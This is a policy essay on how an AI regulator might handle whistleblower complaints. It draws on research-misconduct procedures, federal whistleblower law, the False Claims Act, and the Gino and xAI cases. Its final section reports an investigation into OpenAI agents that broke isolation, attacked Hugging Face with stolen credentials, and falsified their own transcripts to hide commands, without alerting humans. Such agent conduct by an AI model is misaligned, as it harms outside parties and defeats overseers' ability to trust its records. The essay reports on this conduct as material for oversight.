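Once the technician has made the allegation, she becomes a possible witness. According to *Handling Misconduct*, from the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), she is not a party to a private dispute with the accused, and the investigating body, rather than the technician, is responsible for a thorough investigation. An older ORI statement, *Policy Clarifies Complainant Role as Witness in Misconduct Cases*, acknowledges that complainants often have their own reputations at stake, but gives them no right to direct the proceedings, so that investigators can stay objective.

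The rule therefore treats the technician and the respondent differently. The university need not tell the technician whether the inquiry led to an investigation, and the eCFR's *Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct* gives the respondent the right to contest ORI's findings. This is defensible because the respondent's career is at risk. But if the university wrongly drops the case, the technician has to rely on someone else to reopen it.

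The eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* allows the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) to respond directly to an allegation at any time, send a case back to the institution with instructions to examine further allegations, or make its own finding. If an institution breaks the regulation, ORI can direct that HHS handle the proceedings instead. An institution must also notify ORI immediately if it has reason to believe that public health or safety is at risk.

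The procedure is weakest at its first stage, the assessment of a complaint. HHS proposed a 30-day limit on assessments but dropped it after commenters called it unrealistic. By HHS's count, 123 institutions and 46 individuals commented on the proposed rule, so the bodies that would have had to meet the deadline were well represented. Assessments now have to be done "promptly", with no fixed limit. The limits for the later stages add up to 300 days even without extensions, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. An AI regulator would need a fixed limit for assessments and shorter limits for the later stages.

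The bigger difference is in who investigates. The rule assumes that the accused is an individual whose employer can investigate under federal supervision. In the Larkfield case the company itself is the accused. The rule does recognise a mild form of this problem in "small institutions", which may have too few people to investigate without a conflict of interest. They can agree to report every allegation to ORI, and federal officials then help to work out a process. A regulator would be wise to treat AI developers of any size the same way when a complaint concerns the company's own conduct.

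### What a stricter screen costs

Suppose an office receives 200 complaints in a year, and a full inquiry would find a real breach in 40 of them. Its initial screening passes 90% of those 40 and 30% of the rest. The office then opens 84 inquiries, of which 36 (43%) find a breach and 48 do not, and it misses the other four breaches.

Then a campaign group, or a rival's supporters, doubles the number of unfounded complaints from 160 to 320. The same screen now passes 96 of them, so the office opens 132 inquiries, of which only 27% are founded. The office could adopt a stricter screen that passes 70% of founded complaints and 10% of unfounded ones.

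| Screen | Complaints | Inquiries opened | Share founded | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 200 | 84 | 43% | 4 |
| Lenient | 360 | 132 | 27% | 4 |
| Strict | 200 | 44 | 64% | 12 |
| Strict | 360 | 60 | 47% | 12 |

Before the campaign, the strict screen avoids 32 wasted inquiries but misses eight more breaches, a ratio of four wasted inquiries avoided per extra missed breach. After the campaign, the ratio is eight. In general, with *F* founded and *U* unfounded complaints, the ratio is *bU*/(*aF*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts by which tightening the screen lowers the pass rates for founded and unfounded complaints. The office should tighten the screen only if missing a breach does less harm than that many wasted inquiries. An unreported gap in a hacking test could easily do more harm than eight wasted inquiries.

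The campaign still does harm if the office keeps the lenient screen. If the office has staff for only 84 inquiries and picks them at random from the 132, it will reach about 23 of the 36 real breaches that passed the screen. The campaign will have caused it to miss about 13 breaches, even though nobody tampered with any evidence. Grouping identical complaints under a single claim in the log is the easiest defence, but it fails against a campaigner who varies the allegations.

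A second stage can help, which is a good reason to copy the research rule's preliminary inquiry. Suppose the office, before the campaign, gives all 84 complaints a short review of the secured records. It wrongly drops three of the 36 founded complaints and rightly drops 36 of the 48 others. That leaves 45 full investigations, 33 of them founded. The strict screen would have led to 44 investigations, 28 of them founded. Finding the five extra breaches takes 84 short reviews, so the method works only if the office can keep them short.

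### What the official figures measure

No public body has yet published figures on complaints about AI developers comparable to those from research-integrity offices, whose rates depend heavily on who compiles them. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) records 713 allegations and 119 closed matters, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 446 and 177. The breakdown below comes from the later report and, for 2024, from a law-firm blog post by Martin and Merrill (2026).

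| How ORI closed the matter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an investigation | 39 | 50 |
| The institution found no misconduct and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| The institution found misconduct but ORI made no finding of its own | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

Only two of that year's 177 closures ended in an ORI finding, about 1%, but institutions had found misconduct in at least 82 of the 127 matters they had fully investigated, or 65%. In those 82, ORI decided that a federal finding was not warranted or that the institution's own measures were enough. The 1% rate therefore does not show that nearly all the complaints were baseless.

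The 65% does not show how many complaints are founded either. ORI opens a case when it receives a completed investigation report, so its cases leave out most complaints that universities turned away early. A case can also close without a finding even if the complainant was right about the facts. The mouse data could be false, as the technician said, because the researcher made an honest mistake.

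Comparing years is also risky. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 2011* gives findings in 13 of 29 closed cases, or 44%, against a historical average of 36%. That is far above today's rate, but ORI closed six times as many matters in 2025 as in 2011. Its backlog figures suggest that it has changed how it counts cases. It began 2024 with 38 cases, opened 117 and closed 119, which should have left 36, but it reports carrying 231 into 2025. Staffing also affects the totals. ORI issued three misconduct rulings in 2021, which it blamed partly on Covid closures and staff shortages, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*.

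The number of complaints is a poor measure of the amount of misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) received 269 allegations in fiscal 2022 (*Annual Report FY 2022*, 2023) and 353 in fiscal 2023 (*Annual Report FY 2023*, 2024). It received 713 in calendar 2024, about double the fiscal 2023 figure. In 2025, allegations fell by 37% while new cases rose by 26%.

The inspector general of the National Science Foundation, another US research funder, publishes figures that are easier to read. According to its *Research Misconduct by the Numbers*, the office received 173 allegations in fiscal 2022 to 2024 and opened 72 cases, or 42%. Of the 68 cases it closed in those years, 24 (35%) ended in a finding or other action, 34 in a warning letter and ten in no action. The office sends a warning letter only when it has concluded that no misconduct occurred. Some of the closed cases began before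 2022, so the percentages do not follow one group of complaints from start to finish.

These rates would not carry over to AI because 47 of the office's 66 allegations in fiscal 2024 concerned plagiarism. An official can often check for plagiarism by comparing two texts, which is easier than comparing two versions of a model.

None of the offices reports how many real breaches its screening missed. An AI regulator could estimate this by investigating a random sample of the complaints it had rejected, but the sample would need to be fairly large. In the example above, the lenient screen rejects 116 of the original 200 complaints, including four that are founded. An audit of 20 of the rejected complaints would have a 46% chance of missing all four.

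### Anonymous, second-hand and bad-faith complaints

Under the research rule, people can make an allegation by any means of communication, as long as they bring it directly to an official. A post on X is therefore not an allegation until somebody sends it to an official. An unsigned letter can be an allegation, and Ohio State's *Respondent and Complainant Standard Operating Procedures* expressly count users of the university's anonymous reporting line as complainants. The *Handbook on Whistleblower Protection in Research* (2023) from ENRIO, a network of European research-integrity offices, recommends that institutions consider anonymous reports because anonymity reduces the fear of retaliation.

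Anonymity makes screening harder, since the officer may have nobody to question and cannot tell whether five complaints came from the same person. A reporting system that lets the officer question the sender without learning their name solves part of this problem. Confidentiality differs from anonymity in that the officer knows the complainant's name but shares it only with those who need it. Neither anonymity nor confidentiality protects a complainant much if the complaint contains details that only their four-person team knew.

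An officer can ask whether a complaint would still point to evidence if nobody had signed it. The Larkfield letter would, because it identifies the test run. A letter stating only that "people here are worried about safety" would give the officer no evidence to look for, and a signature would add little.

Institutions disagree about second-hand complaints. HHS defines good faith as a reasonable belief based on what the person knew at the time, which can include what a colleague told her. The *Research Misconduct Policy* (2026) of North Memorial, an American hospital group, excludes hearsay and forwarded allegations that are already public. Federal protection against retaliation depends on good faith, so North Memorial's narrower wording could leave someone who passes on a colleague's warning unprotected.

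Excluding second-hand claims keeps out a lot of repetition, but a similar policy would make an AI regulator ignore much of the OpenAI Files, even where they lead to a document that nobody has examined. The regulator would do better to let a second-hand claim open a case but give it no weight as evidence. For example, if the engineer's flatmate reports the four-day test, the investigator can still get the log.

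Under the rule, a complaint is in bad faith if the complainant knows of information that would disprove it or recklessly disregards such information. Disliking the accused is not bad faith. Good faith is not one of the three criteria for opening an inquiry, so a university may not reject a specific and credible claim just because it distrusts the sender. Good faith should also be judged separately for each claim. If the Larkfield engineer had written that the tests took four days when she knew they took eight, she would have lied about their length but still been right about the version. The regulator could deal with the lie separately after it finished investigating the tests.

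### Whether motive should count

The usual argument for ignoring a complainant's motive is that it doesn't change the evidence, such as what a server log contains. The people with the strongest motives, such as dismissed employees and rivals, often know where to look. If motive affected the decision to investigate, every respondent would begin by attacking the complainant.

The opposing case is serious, because a complainant's motive can help predict whether a complaint is founded. Suppose half of the original 200 complaints come from people with something to gain, and only 10 of those are founded, compared with 30 of the other 100. After the lenient screen, 25% of the remaining complaints from interested people are founded, against 56% of the rest. If the office has to tighten its screen, it should start with the interested complaints. Applying the strict screen only to them avoids nine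 wasted inquiries for each extra breach missed, compared with just over two if the office applies it only to the others.

That argument supports asking interested complainants for more evidence, but not rejecting them outright. If the office refused all hundred, it would open 48 inquiries and miss 13 breaches. If it applied the strict screen to everyone, whatever their motive, it would open 44 inquiries and miss 12 breaches. Even with figures that make motive a strong signal, a ban does slightly worse than looking more closely at the evidence.

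In practice the signal would be weaker. An intake officer cannot easily tell who has something to gain, and the respondent would readily point this out but should not influence the screening. A rival who knew about the policy could pass its file to a watchdog group with no visible interest. Dismissed employees could not hide their interest so easily, so the policy would most disadvantage insiders who had already been punished for speaking up.

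A complainant's motive should therefore count only where a claim depends on the complainant's word. If the engineer says that her manager admitted everything in a private conversation, and she has just lost a promotion to that manager, the officer can reasonably ask for a message or another witness before opening that part of the case. The lost promotion is irrelevant to the claim about the model version, but the officer should still note it in the log, where the investigator will see it when deciding whose account to check first.

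## What the complainant may do once an inquiry has begun

Once the regulator opens a case on the Larkfield complaint, it must decide how much of the inquiry the engineer may see and influence. It could thank her for the tip and never contact her again, or let her run the case herself. US federal law has a procedure close to each extreme, and the two have different flaws.

### From informant to party

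A complainant who is only an informant reports what she knows and takes no further part. A witness also answers questions and produces documents, as the complainant does under the research-misconduct rule. A consulted party reads the findings and comments on them. A full party brings the case in her own right and, in the strongest version of the role, chooses which claims to pursue and whether to settle.

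| Role | May see | May propose | May contest | May appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant | An acknowledgement, if she left an address | Where to look, in the original complaint | Nothing | No |
| Witness | The record of her own interview | Documents and other witnesses | Errors in that record | No |
| Consulted party | The report, as a draft or when finished | Documents, witnesses and further questions | The findings, in written comments | At most, she may ask for a review |
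| Full party | The other side's evidence | The claims, the witnesses and the terms of a settlement | Evidence and rulings, before a judge | Yes |

Procedures vary, and a regulator can mix the roles. The biggest change is in the last row. If the engineer only comments on a report, the panel can weigh her comments like any other evidence, but if she chooses the claims, she can steer the findings just as she could by writing the scope.

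Unless the complainant is a full party, only the respondent can appeal, as under the research-misconduct rule. A regulator can reduce this imbalance by letting the complainant ask a second official to check whether the investigator ignored evidence, without letting her demand a different result.

### The accused agency investigates itself

The US Office of Special Counsel receives reports of wrongdoing, called disclosures, from federal employees. Under section 1213 of title 5 of the US Code, the Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure reveals a breach of law, gross mismanagement, or a specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. If so, the Special Counsel sends it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and sign a written report within 60 days, unless the Special Counsel agrees to an extension.

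The whistleblower normally receives a copy of the report and has 15 days to comment, but she gets no copy if the agency has referred evidence of a crime to the Attorney General. The Special Counsel then decides whether the findings "appear reasonable", may ask for a supplementary report, and sends everything, including her comments, to the President and the relevant committees of Congress. The Office of Special Counsel has also published whistleblowers' comments online next to the agencies' reports. But section 1213 does not let the whistleblower appeal, or let the Special Counsel replace the agency's findings with its own.

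The Special Counsel can require an agency to investigate only if the disclosure came from one of its current or former employees, someone who had applied to work there, or another federal employee who learned of the problem on the job. The Special Counsel may pass on a campaign group's letter, but the agency then only has to reply saying what it is doing about the problem.

The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives these results:

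| Fiscal year | Disclosures received | Referred to agency heads | Agency reports sent to the President and Congress | Wrongdoing confirmed at least in part | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 | 26 |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 | 17 |

The outcomes for the last two years add up to slightly fewer than the number of reports, and many of the reports concern referrals from earlier years. Over the four years, agencies confirmed at least some wrongdoing in 153 of 236 reports, or 65%, so agencies that investigate themselves do not always clear themselves. In one case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration said that it had labelled working mines in the US Pacific territories "abandoned", which let it skip legally required inspections. The agency's investigation found that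 the employees were right.

The Special Counsel refers only the most promising disclosures, which makes the 65% less impressive. An agency can also confirm a minor part of a complaint and reject the rest, and nobody routinely repeats the investigations to see what the agencies missed.

Disclosures almost tripled between 2022 and 2025, but referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year, so the share referred fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* treats the low rate as a failure of oversight, though it counts 27 referrals in 2025 rather than 23. The totals could mean that the extra disclosures were weaker or that the office, with about 123 staff, had no time to develop more cases.

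Agencies also miss the deadline. The Special Counsel now publishes a list of overdue reports. The first version had 39 entries, including eight each for Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

If an AI regulator copied this procedure, it would send the engineer's letter to Larkfield's chief executive. Suppose the company truthfully reported that the tests took eight days but did not say which version of the model was tested. The engineer could point out the omission because she had raised the issue herself. But she did not know that Larkfield had trained the model further after the tests, so she could not mention it in her comments. Complainants who have a right to comment can point out only the gaps they recognise. A federal agency at least answers to the President and Congress for a poor report, while a private developer might answer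 to nobody. The regulator would therefore need the power to inspect the records itself.

### The whistleblower sues for the government

The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company for defrauding the US government. The person who brings this *qui tam* suit, called the relator, files in secret, and the case stays sealed for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates. The department can take the case over, leave the relator to pursue it, or have it dismissed. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the relator typically receives 15% to 30% of the money, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

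Larkfield's misleading safety report alone would not support such a suit, because the Act protects public money. But suppose Larkfield had sold the model to a federal agency for $4 million under a contract that required the promised tests. If a court treated the whole price as the loss, it would triple that amount to $12 million, and a 25% share would give the engineer $3 million.

This arrangement resembles the economists' model of paid advocates described earlier. The engineer has a strong reason to look for evidence, Larkfield has a strong reason to answer it, and a judge or jury decides. She can also continue the case if officials lose interest, which a whistleblower cannot do under section 1213.

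The amounts in this table, in millions of dollars, come from the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*:

| Fiscal year | New whistleblower suits | Recovered where the government pursued the case | Recovered where it declined | Paid to whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 660 | 807 | 1,199 | 500 |
| 2023 | 712 | 2,029 | 500 | 486 |
| 2024 | 980 | 2,318 | 312 | 479 |
| 2025 | 1,297 | 3,052 | 2,288 | 330 |

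Since 1986, whistleblower suits have brought in about $61 billion, 13% of it in cases that the government declined to join. That 13% is the best evidence for letting complainants act alone, because the companies might otherwise have kept much of that money. But in some years a few large cases account for most of the money. Akin's *DOJ Record Year Of False Claims Act Enforcement Forecasts Even Greater Focus* reports that private parties who went to trial without the government won a $1.64 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen. That is more than two-thirds of the 2025 figure for declined cases.

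The 2025 total also includes money that the government may never receive. The department pays whistleblowers only from what it has collected, and that year they got only about 2% of the amount listed for declined cases, far below the usual share. The totals do not include the proportion of suits that succeed, so they cannot be compared with the 65% for agencies that investigate themselves.

The main problem with this design for an inquiry into safety conduct is that the lawsuit may never establish what happened. The engineer would have to prove that Larkfield made its false claim knowingly, and the investigator found no evidence of what her manager knew. She might lose even though she was right that the team had tested the wrong version. Or Larkfield might pay to end the case. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that the consulting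 firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to pay $25 million over allegations about its hiring and promotion practices, without admitting wrongdoing. A settlement like that compensates the government, but Larkfield's customers still would not know whether anyone had tested the model they were using.

The government is also tightening its control over relators. Paul Perkins, who helped revise the Justice Department's guidance before he left for a law firm, told Bloomberg that the department would use its power to dismiss suits "more aggressively", sometimes in cases it had earlier left alone. The new guidance also gives defendants an opportunity to ask for dismissal. Perkins partly attributed the growth in suits to people who use AI to search data for signs of fraud. They may have no inside knowledge, which makes a government check more useful. But if officials dismiss suits because defendants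 lobbied them, relators lose their independence from government, which is the design's main advantage.

Some defendants argue that the Constitution bars private people from using this power. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024, reasoning that relators are government officers who were not properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed her decision on 1 September 2026 because a relator holds no "continuing position", according to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*. It sent two other constitutional arguments back to her court. Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* notes that four other circuits also hold that relators are not officers, and that similar challenges are pending in the Third Circuit.

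Section 1213 prevents the accuser from controlling the findings, but it has the accused write them. The accused cannot suppress a case under the False Claims Act, but the accuser has a financial stake in the outcome. An AI regulator can avoid both problems by appointing an investigator who depends on neither side and giving the engineer a consultative role.

### The Gino case

Harvard University's case against Francesca Gino, a business school professor who studied dishonesty, began with an accusation from outsiders. In 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, the behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada, privately told the school that they suspected someone had falsified data in four papers she had co-written. They had worked mainly from data files they could obtain without Harvard's help. In one spreadsheet, some rows were out of order, and a hidden record of the order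 of calculations suggested that someone had moved them from one experimental group to another.

The bloggers could show that the data looked altered, but they could not search Gino's computers or question her assistants, as the school could. After a preliminary inquiry, the school appointed an investigation committee of three professors, who interviewed witnesses and hired an outside forensic firm to compare earlier versions of the data with the published ones. In March 2023 the committee concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct. She denied it, and argued that assistants might have made mistakes or that somebody else might have tampered with the files. The committee found these explanations unconvincing.

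The business school's dean, who was not on the committee, put her on unpaid leave in June 2023. Data Colada published its analyses only after that. In May 2025 the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing board, revoked her tenure.

Gino sued Harvard, the dean and the three bloggers in August 2023 for at least $25 million. She accused them of defamation, and accused Harvard of sex discrimination and breach of contract. She also said the school had written a new misconduct policy after hearing from the bloggers and then applied it to her. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the defamation claims against Harvard and the bloggers, but let her pursue contract claims against Harvard over how it had disciplined her.

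The committee did its own forensic work, so Harvard did not have to rely on the bloggers' inferences. A reader who distrusted Data Colada could examine the file comparison instead. Gino also had the chance to answer the evidence before the school acted, which she would not have had if the bloggers had published first.

For well over a year, other researchers kept citing and building on the four papers without knowing they were in doubt. An AI inquiry kept secret that long could leave customers using an unsafe model, so a regulator may have to issue a provisional warning before it knows who is to blame.

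Handing over the case did not protect the bloggers from being sued, and supporters raised more than $300,000 for their legal defence. Separating the roles of complainant and investigator can make a finding more reliable, but a complainant who also speaks in public still needs legal protection. Gino's contract claims show why an AI regulator should also publish its procedure before the first complaint arrives, so that no respondent can say the regulator designed it for their case.

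### What the complainant is owed

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets out what a complainant can expect while someone else investigates. It covers people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned of through their work. Whoever receives the report must generally acknowledge it within seven days. The employer or public authority then has up to three months to give feedback, though an authority may take up to six in justified cases. Without the reporter's consent, the recipient may reveal her identity only to staff authorised to handle the report, or where the law requires it for an investigation or court case.

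Feedback under the Directive means information about what the recipient of a report has done or plans to do, and why. The Larkfield regulator could meet this requirement by telling the engineer that it had opened a case on all three of her claims and obtained the server logs, and that it expected to finish in May. It would not have to show her the logs or ask her to approve the findings.

The deadlines for feedback give the complainant some leverage, even though she cannot make the investigator agree with her. Under the Directive, a person who has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit can go public and keep her legal protection, so an authority that ignores her risks public disclosure. Silence is also bad for the inquiry. An engineer who has heard nothing for six months may reasonably conclude that nobody is investigating, and take her messages to a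 journalist before the investigator has interviewed her colleagues.

A complainant who learns early what other witnesses said may adjust her memory to match. The investigator should therefore update her on progress during the inquiry but withhold the evidence until the interviews are over. She can then read the parts of the draft report that concern her claims and correct mistakes, such as a misidentified test run. If the regulator publishes her comments with the final report, as the Office of Special Counsel has done, readers can see where she disagrees.

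Confidentiality cannot be absolute. Under section 1213, the Special Counsel may reveal a whistleblower's identity without her consent if an imminent crime or an imminent danger to public health or safety makes it necessary. An AI regulator should tell complainants about any such exception before they give their names.

### Why retaliation needs a separate track

If Larkfield dismissed the engineer, she would be the injured party in a dispute over her job as well as a witness, and would need to see the company's reasons, challenge them and appeal. If the regulator decided both matters in one proceeding, it would have to either give her those rights over the safety findings too or deny them in the dispute over her job.

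Section 1213 covers only the disclosure. The Special Counsel's own staff investigate the retaliation claim under section 1214. They must give the employee a named contact within 15 days and report to her regularly on progress. At least ten days before closing the case, they must show her the proposed findings and legal conclusions. In fiscal 2025 the office obtained results favourable to the employee in 219 cases of alleged reprisal for whistleblowing. It also negotiated 44 stays across all personnel complaints, which put a personnel decision on hold during the investigation. An employee about to lose her job needs that kind of help within days, long before anyone could finish examining a model.

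The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) describes a case in which US Customs and Border Protection investigated disclosures by one of its officials, while the Special Counsel separately investigated the official's retaliation claim. The Special Counsel found that the agency had unlawfully created a hostile work environment, and the official received damages in a settlement.

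Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, combines a retaliation claim with accusations about safety. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and sued it and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly warned about the lack of safeguards on the chatbot Grok. He also alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted safety measures that Musk expected, and that Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on safety.

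Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* also reports an allegation that Ba tried to avoid a legally required EU audit of Grok Code 1 by misrepresenting its metrics. According to the complaint, Ba also said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. These are all Kim's claims, and neither company had commented when the two outlets reported the lawsuit. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

A court would look for Ba's motive in his messages from the weeks before the dismissal and in Kim's performance reviews, while a regulator investigating Grok Code 1 would compare the reported metrics with the test records. Kim's lawyers also cite the episode in which Grok likened itself to Hitler as proof that he was right. That episode may support Kim's view of Grok, but it reveals little about why Ba dismissed him.

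US law protects federal employees who reasonably believe they are reporting wrongdoing, so a ruling on retaliation may be possible before anyone has settled the safety question. If a retaliation case had to wait for the safety findings, a company could delay the case by obstructing the safety inquiry.

The week before Kim sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, announced that he would be its president. He took the post months after Ba dismissed him, so it cannot be the reason for the dismissal. In a safety inquiry, an investigator should record the post as an interest and should not hire the Center to examine xAI's models. In his own lawsuit, Kim openly argues for his own side, as the court expects.

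When separate bodies handle the employment claim and the safety inquiry, some witnesses give evidence twice, and the two bodies may reach conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Sharing documents reduces both problems, provided that each body makes its own decision. The extra work is worthwhile because an employee can settle a claim about his job without resolving the safety question. Kim is seeking compensatory and punitive damages. If xAI paid him to drop the case, he would have his remedy, but a regulator would still need to find out whether the Grok Code 1 metrics were accurate.

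## Choosing an outside investigator

The Larkfield regulator appointed an outside specialist to read the server logs. The field is so small that insisting on someone with no ties at all might leave the regulator with nobody who understood the logs. It therefore needs a way to tell which ties matter.

### A test of independence

US government auditors already have a method for assessing their own independence. It is in *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. An auditor lists the threats to her independence, judges how serious they are separately and together, and looks for safeguards, such as taking a colleague off the team. If no safeguard is enough, she should normally turn the work down. She has to be independent in appearance as well as in fact.

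The Yellow Book names seven kinds of threat to an auditor's independence. She could gain from the result (self-interest) or be judging her own earlier work (self-review). Her political, ideological or other convictions may keep her from being objective (bias). She may have a long or close relationship with someone involved (familiarity), or face outside pressure (undue influence). She may have made decisions for the organisation she is auditing (management participation). Her office's place within government may also prevent it from doing the work objectively (structural threat).

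These rules concern the auditor's ties to the organisation under audit. When a complaint prompts an inquiry, the regulator should ask the same questions about the investigator's ties to the complainant.

| Subject | Yellow Book threat | Ties to the developer | Ties to the complainant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Self-interest | Shares in the developer or a rival, or hopes of future work | A shared funder, or a share of any fine |
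| Employment | Self-interest, familiarity, management participation | A past or promised job, or decisions made on the developer's behalf | A past or promised job with the complainant's organisation |
| Friendship and family | Familiarity | A partner, housemate or close friend on the staff | The same ties to the complainant |
| Public statements | Bias | Has said that the developer did nothing wrong | Has said that the complaint is true |
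| Shared cause | Bias | Has lobbied alongside the developer | Has campaigned alongside the complainant |
| Own earlier work | Self-review | Approved the tests now in dispute | Helped to write the complaint |
| Control | Undue influence, structural | The developer can withhold records, end the inquiry or edit the report | The complainant can choose the questions or approve the wording |

A person should not investigate if they have a current financial stake in either side, have a partner or close relative on either side, were involved in the disputed work, or have already announced whether this particular complaint is true. Older ties are easier to manage. A specialist who left Larkfield three years ago and owns none of its shares could investigate a team he never worked with, as long as he disclosed the job. Before any complaint arrives, the regulator should set how long ago such ties must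 have ended, and two years would be a reasonable start.

An inquiry's terms determine who controls it, so choosing a different investigator does not remove a company's control. If Larkfield decides which logs investigators may see, a specialist with no ties to the company will miss the same evidence as a former employee.

Whoever chooses the investigator also has to consider a candidate's ties together. Suppose that the Larkfield specialist advised a rival developer last year, once taught the engineer who complained, and has written that short hacking tests are worthless. He might be acceptable with any one of these ties, but all three would incline him against Larkfield, and a reasonable outsider would doubt his impartiality. A former job at Larkfield would not cancel out these ties, and it would give the engineer a reason to doubt him too.

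### The Hugging Face investigation

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much capable investigators can find out, and how much they must leave unexamined, when the respondent sets the terms. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. A week later METR published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such an incident, and on 29 July it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to carry out the analysis.

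Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them as a METR contractor. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

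They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. The first six resembled questions in METR's outline, and OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreed scope excluded three other topics from the outline: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

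OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence the investigators saw came from the last week of that period. OpenAI staff had already told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine the earlier message board use or the later compromises.

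#### What they found

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart met on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the investigators, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of meeting, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal answers, but they wrongly believed that the program would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. Forlini notes that the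 press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, found that between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries because the agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The investigators were therefore relying on records that the agents had partly falsified. The examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification.

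#### How the evidence grew

OpenAI at first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice.

| Visit | Evidence from OpenAI | Position at the end of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, followed by 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries | Too little time, and too many doubts about the data, for confident conclusions |
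| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI had selected them | Most of the agent activity in the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | They had a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why the total is so much higher than the number of messages.

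The investigators discovered the gap in the transcripts by picking messages at random from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, their sample included 15 messages about the attack, and they could match only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI matched six with a more careful search, and after a larger check it estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. On the last visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%, far above the earlier 30%.

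This check tests one set of the respondent's records against another, so other inquiries could copy it. It would not detect doctoring if the respondent had altered both sets. It also depended on OpenAI's willingness to continue. If the company had stopped after the first visit, the investigators would have had to report on less than a third of the activity and would not have known that the agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts.

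#### Letting AI read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. At a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty working years, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader did not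 make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

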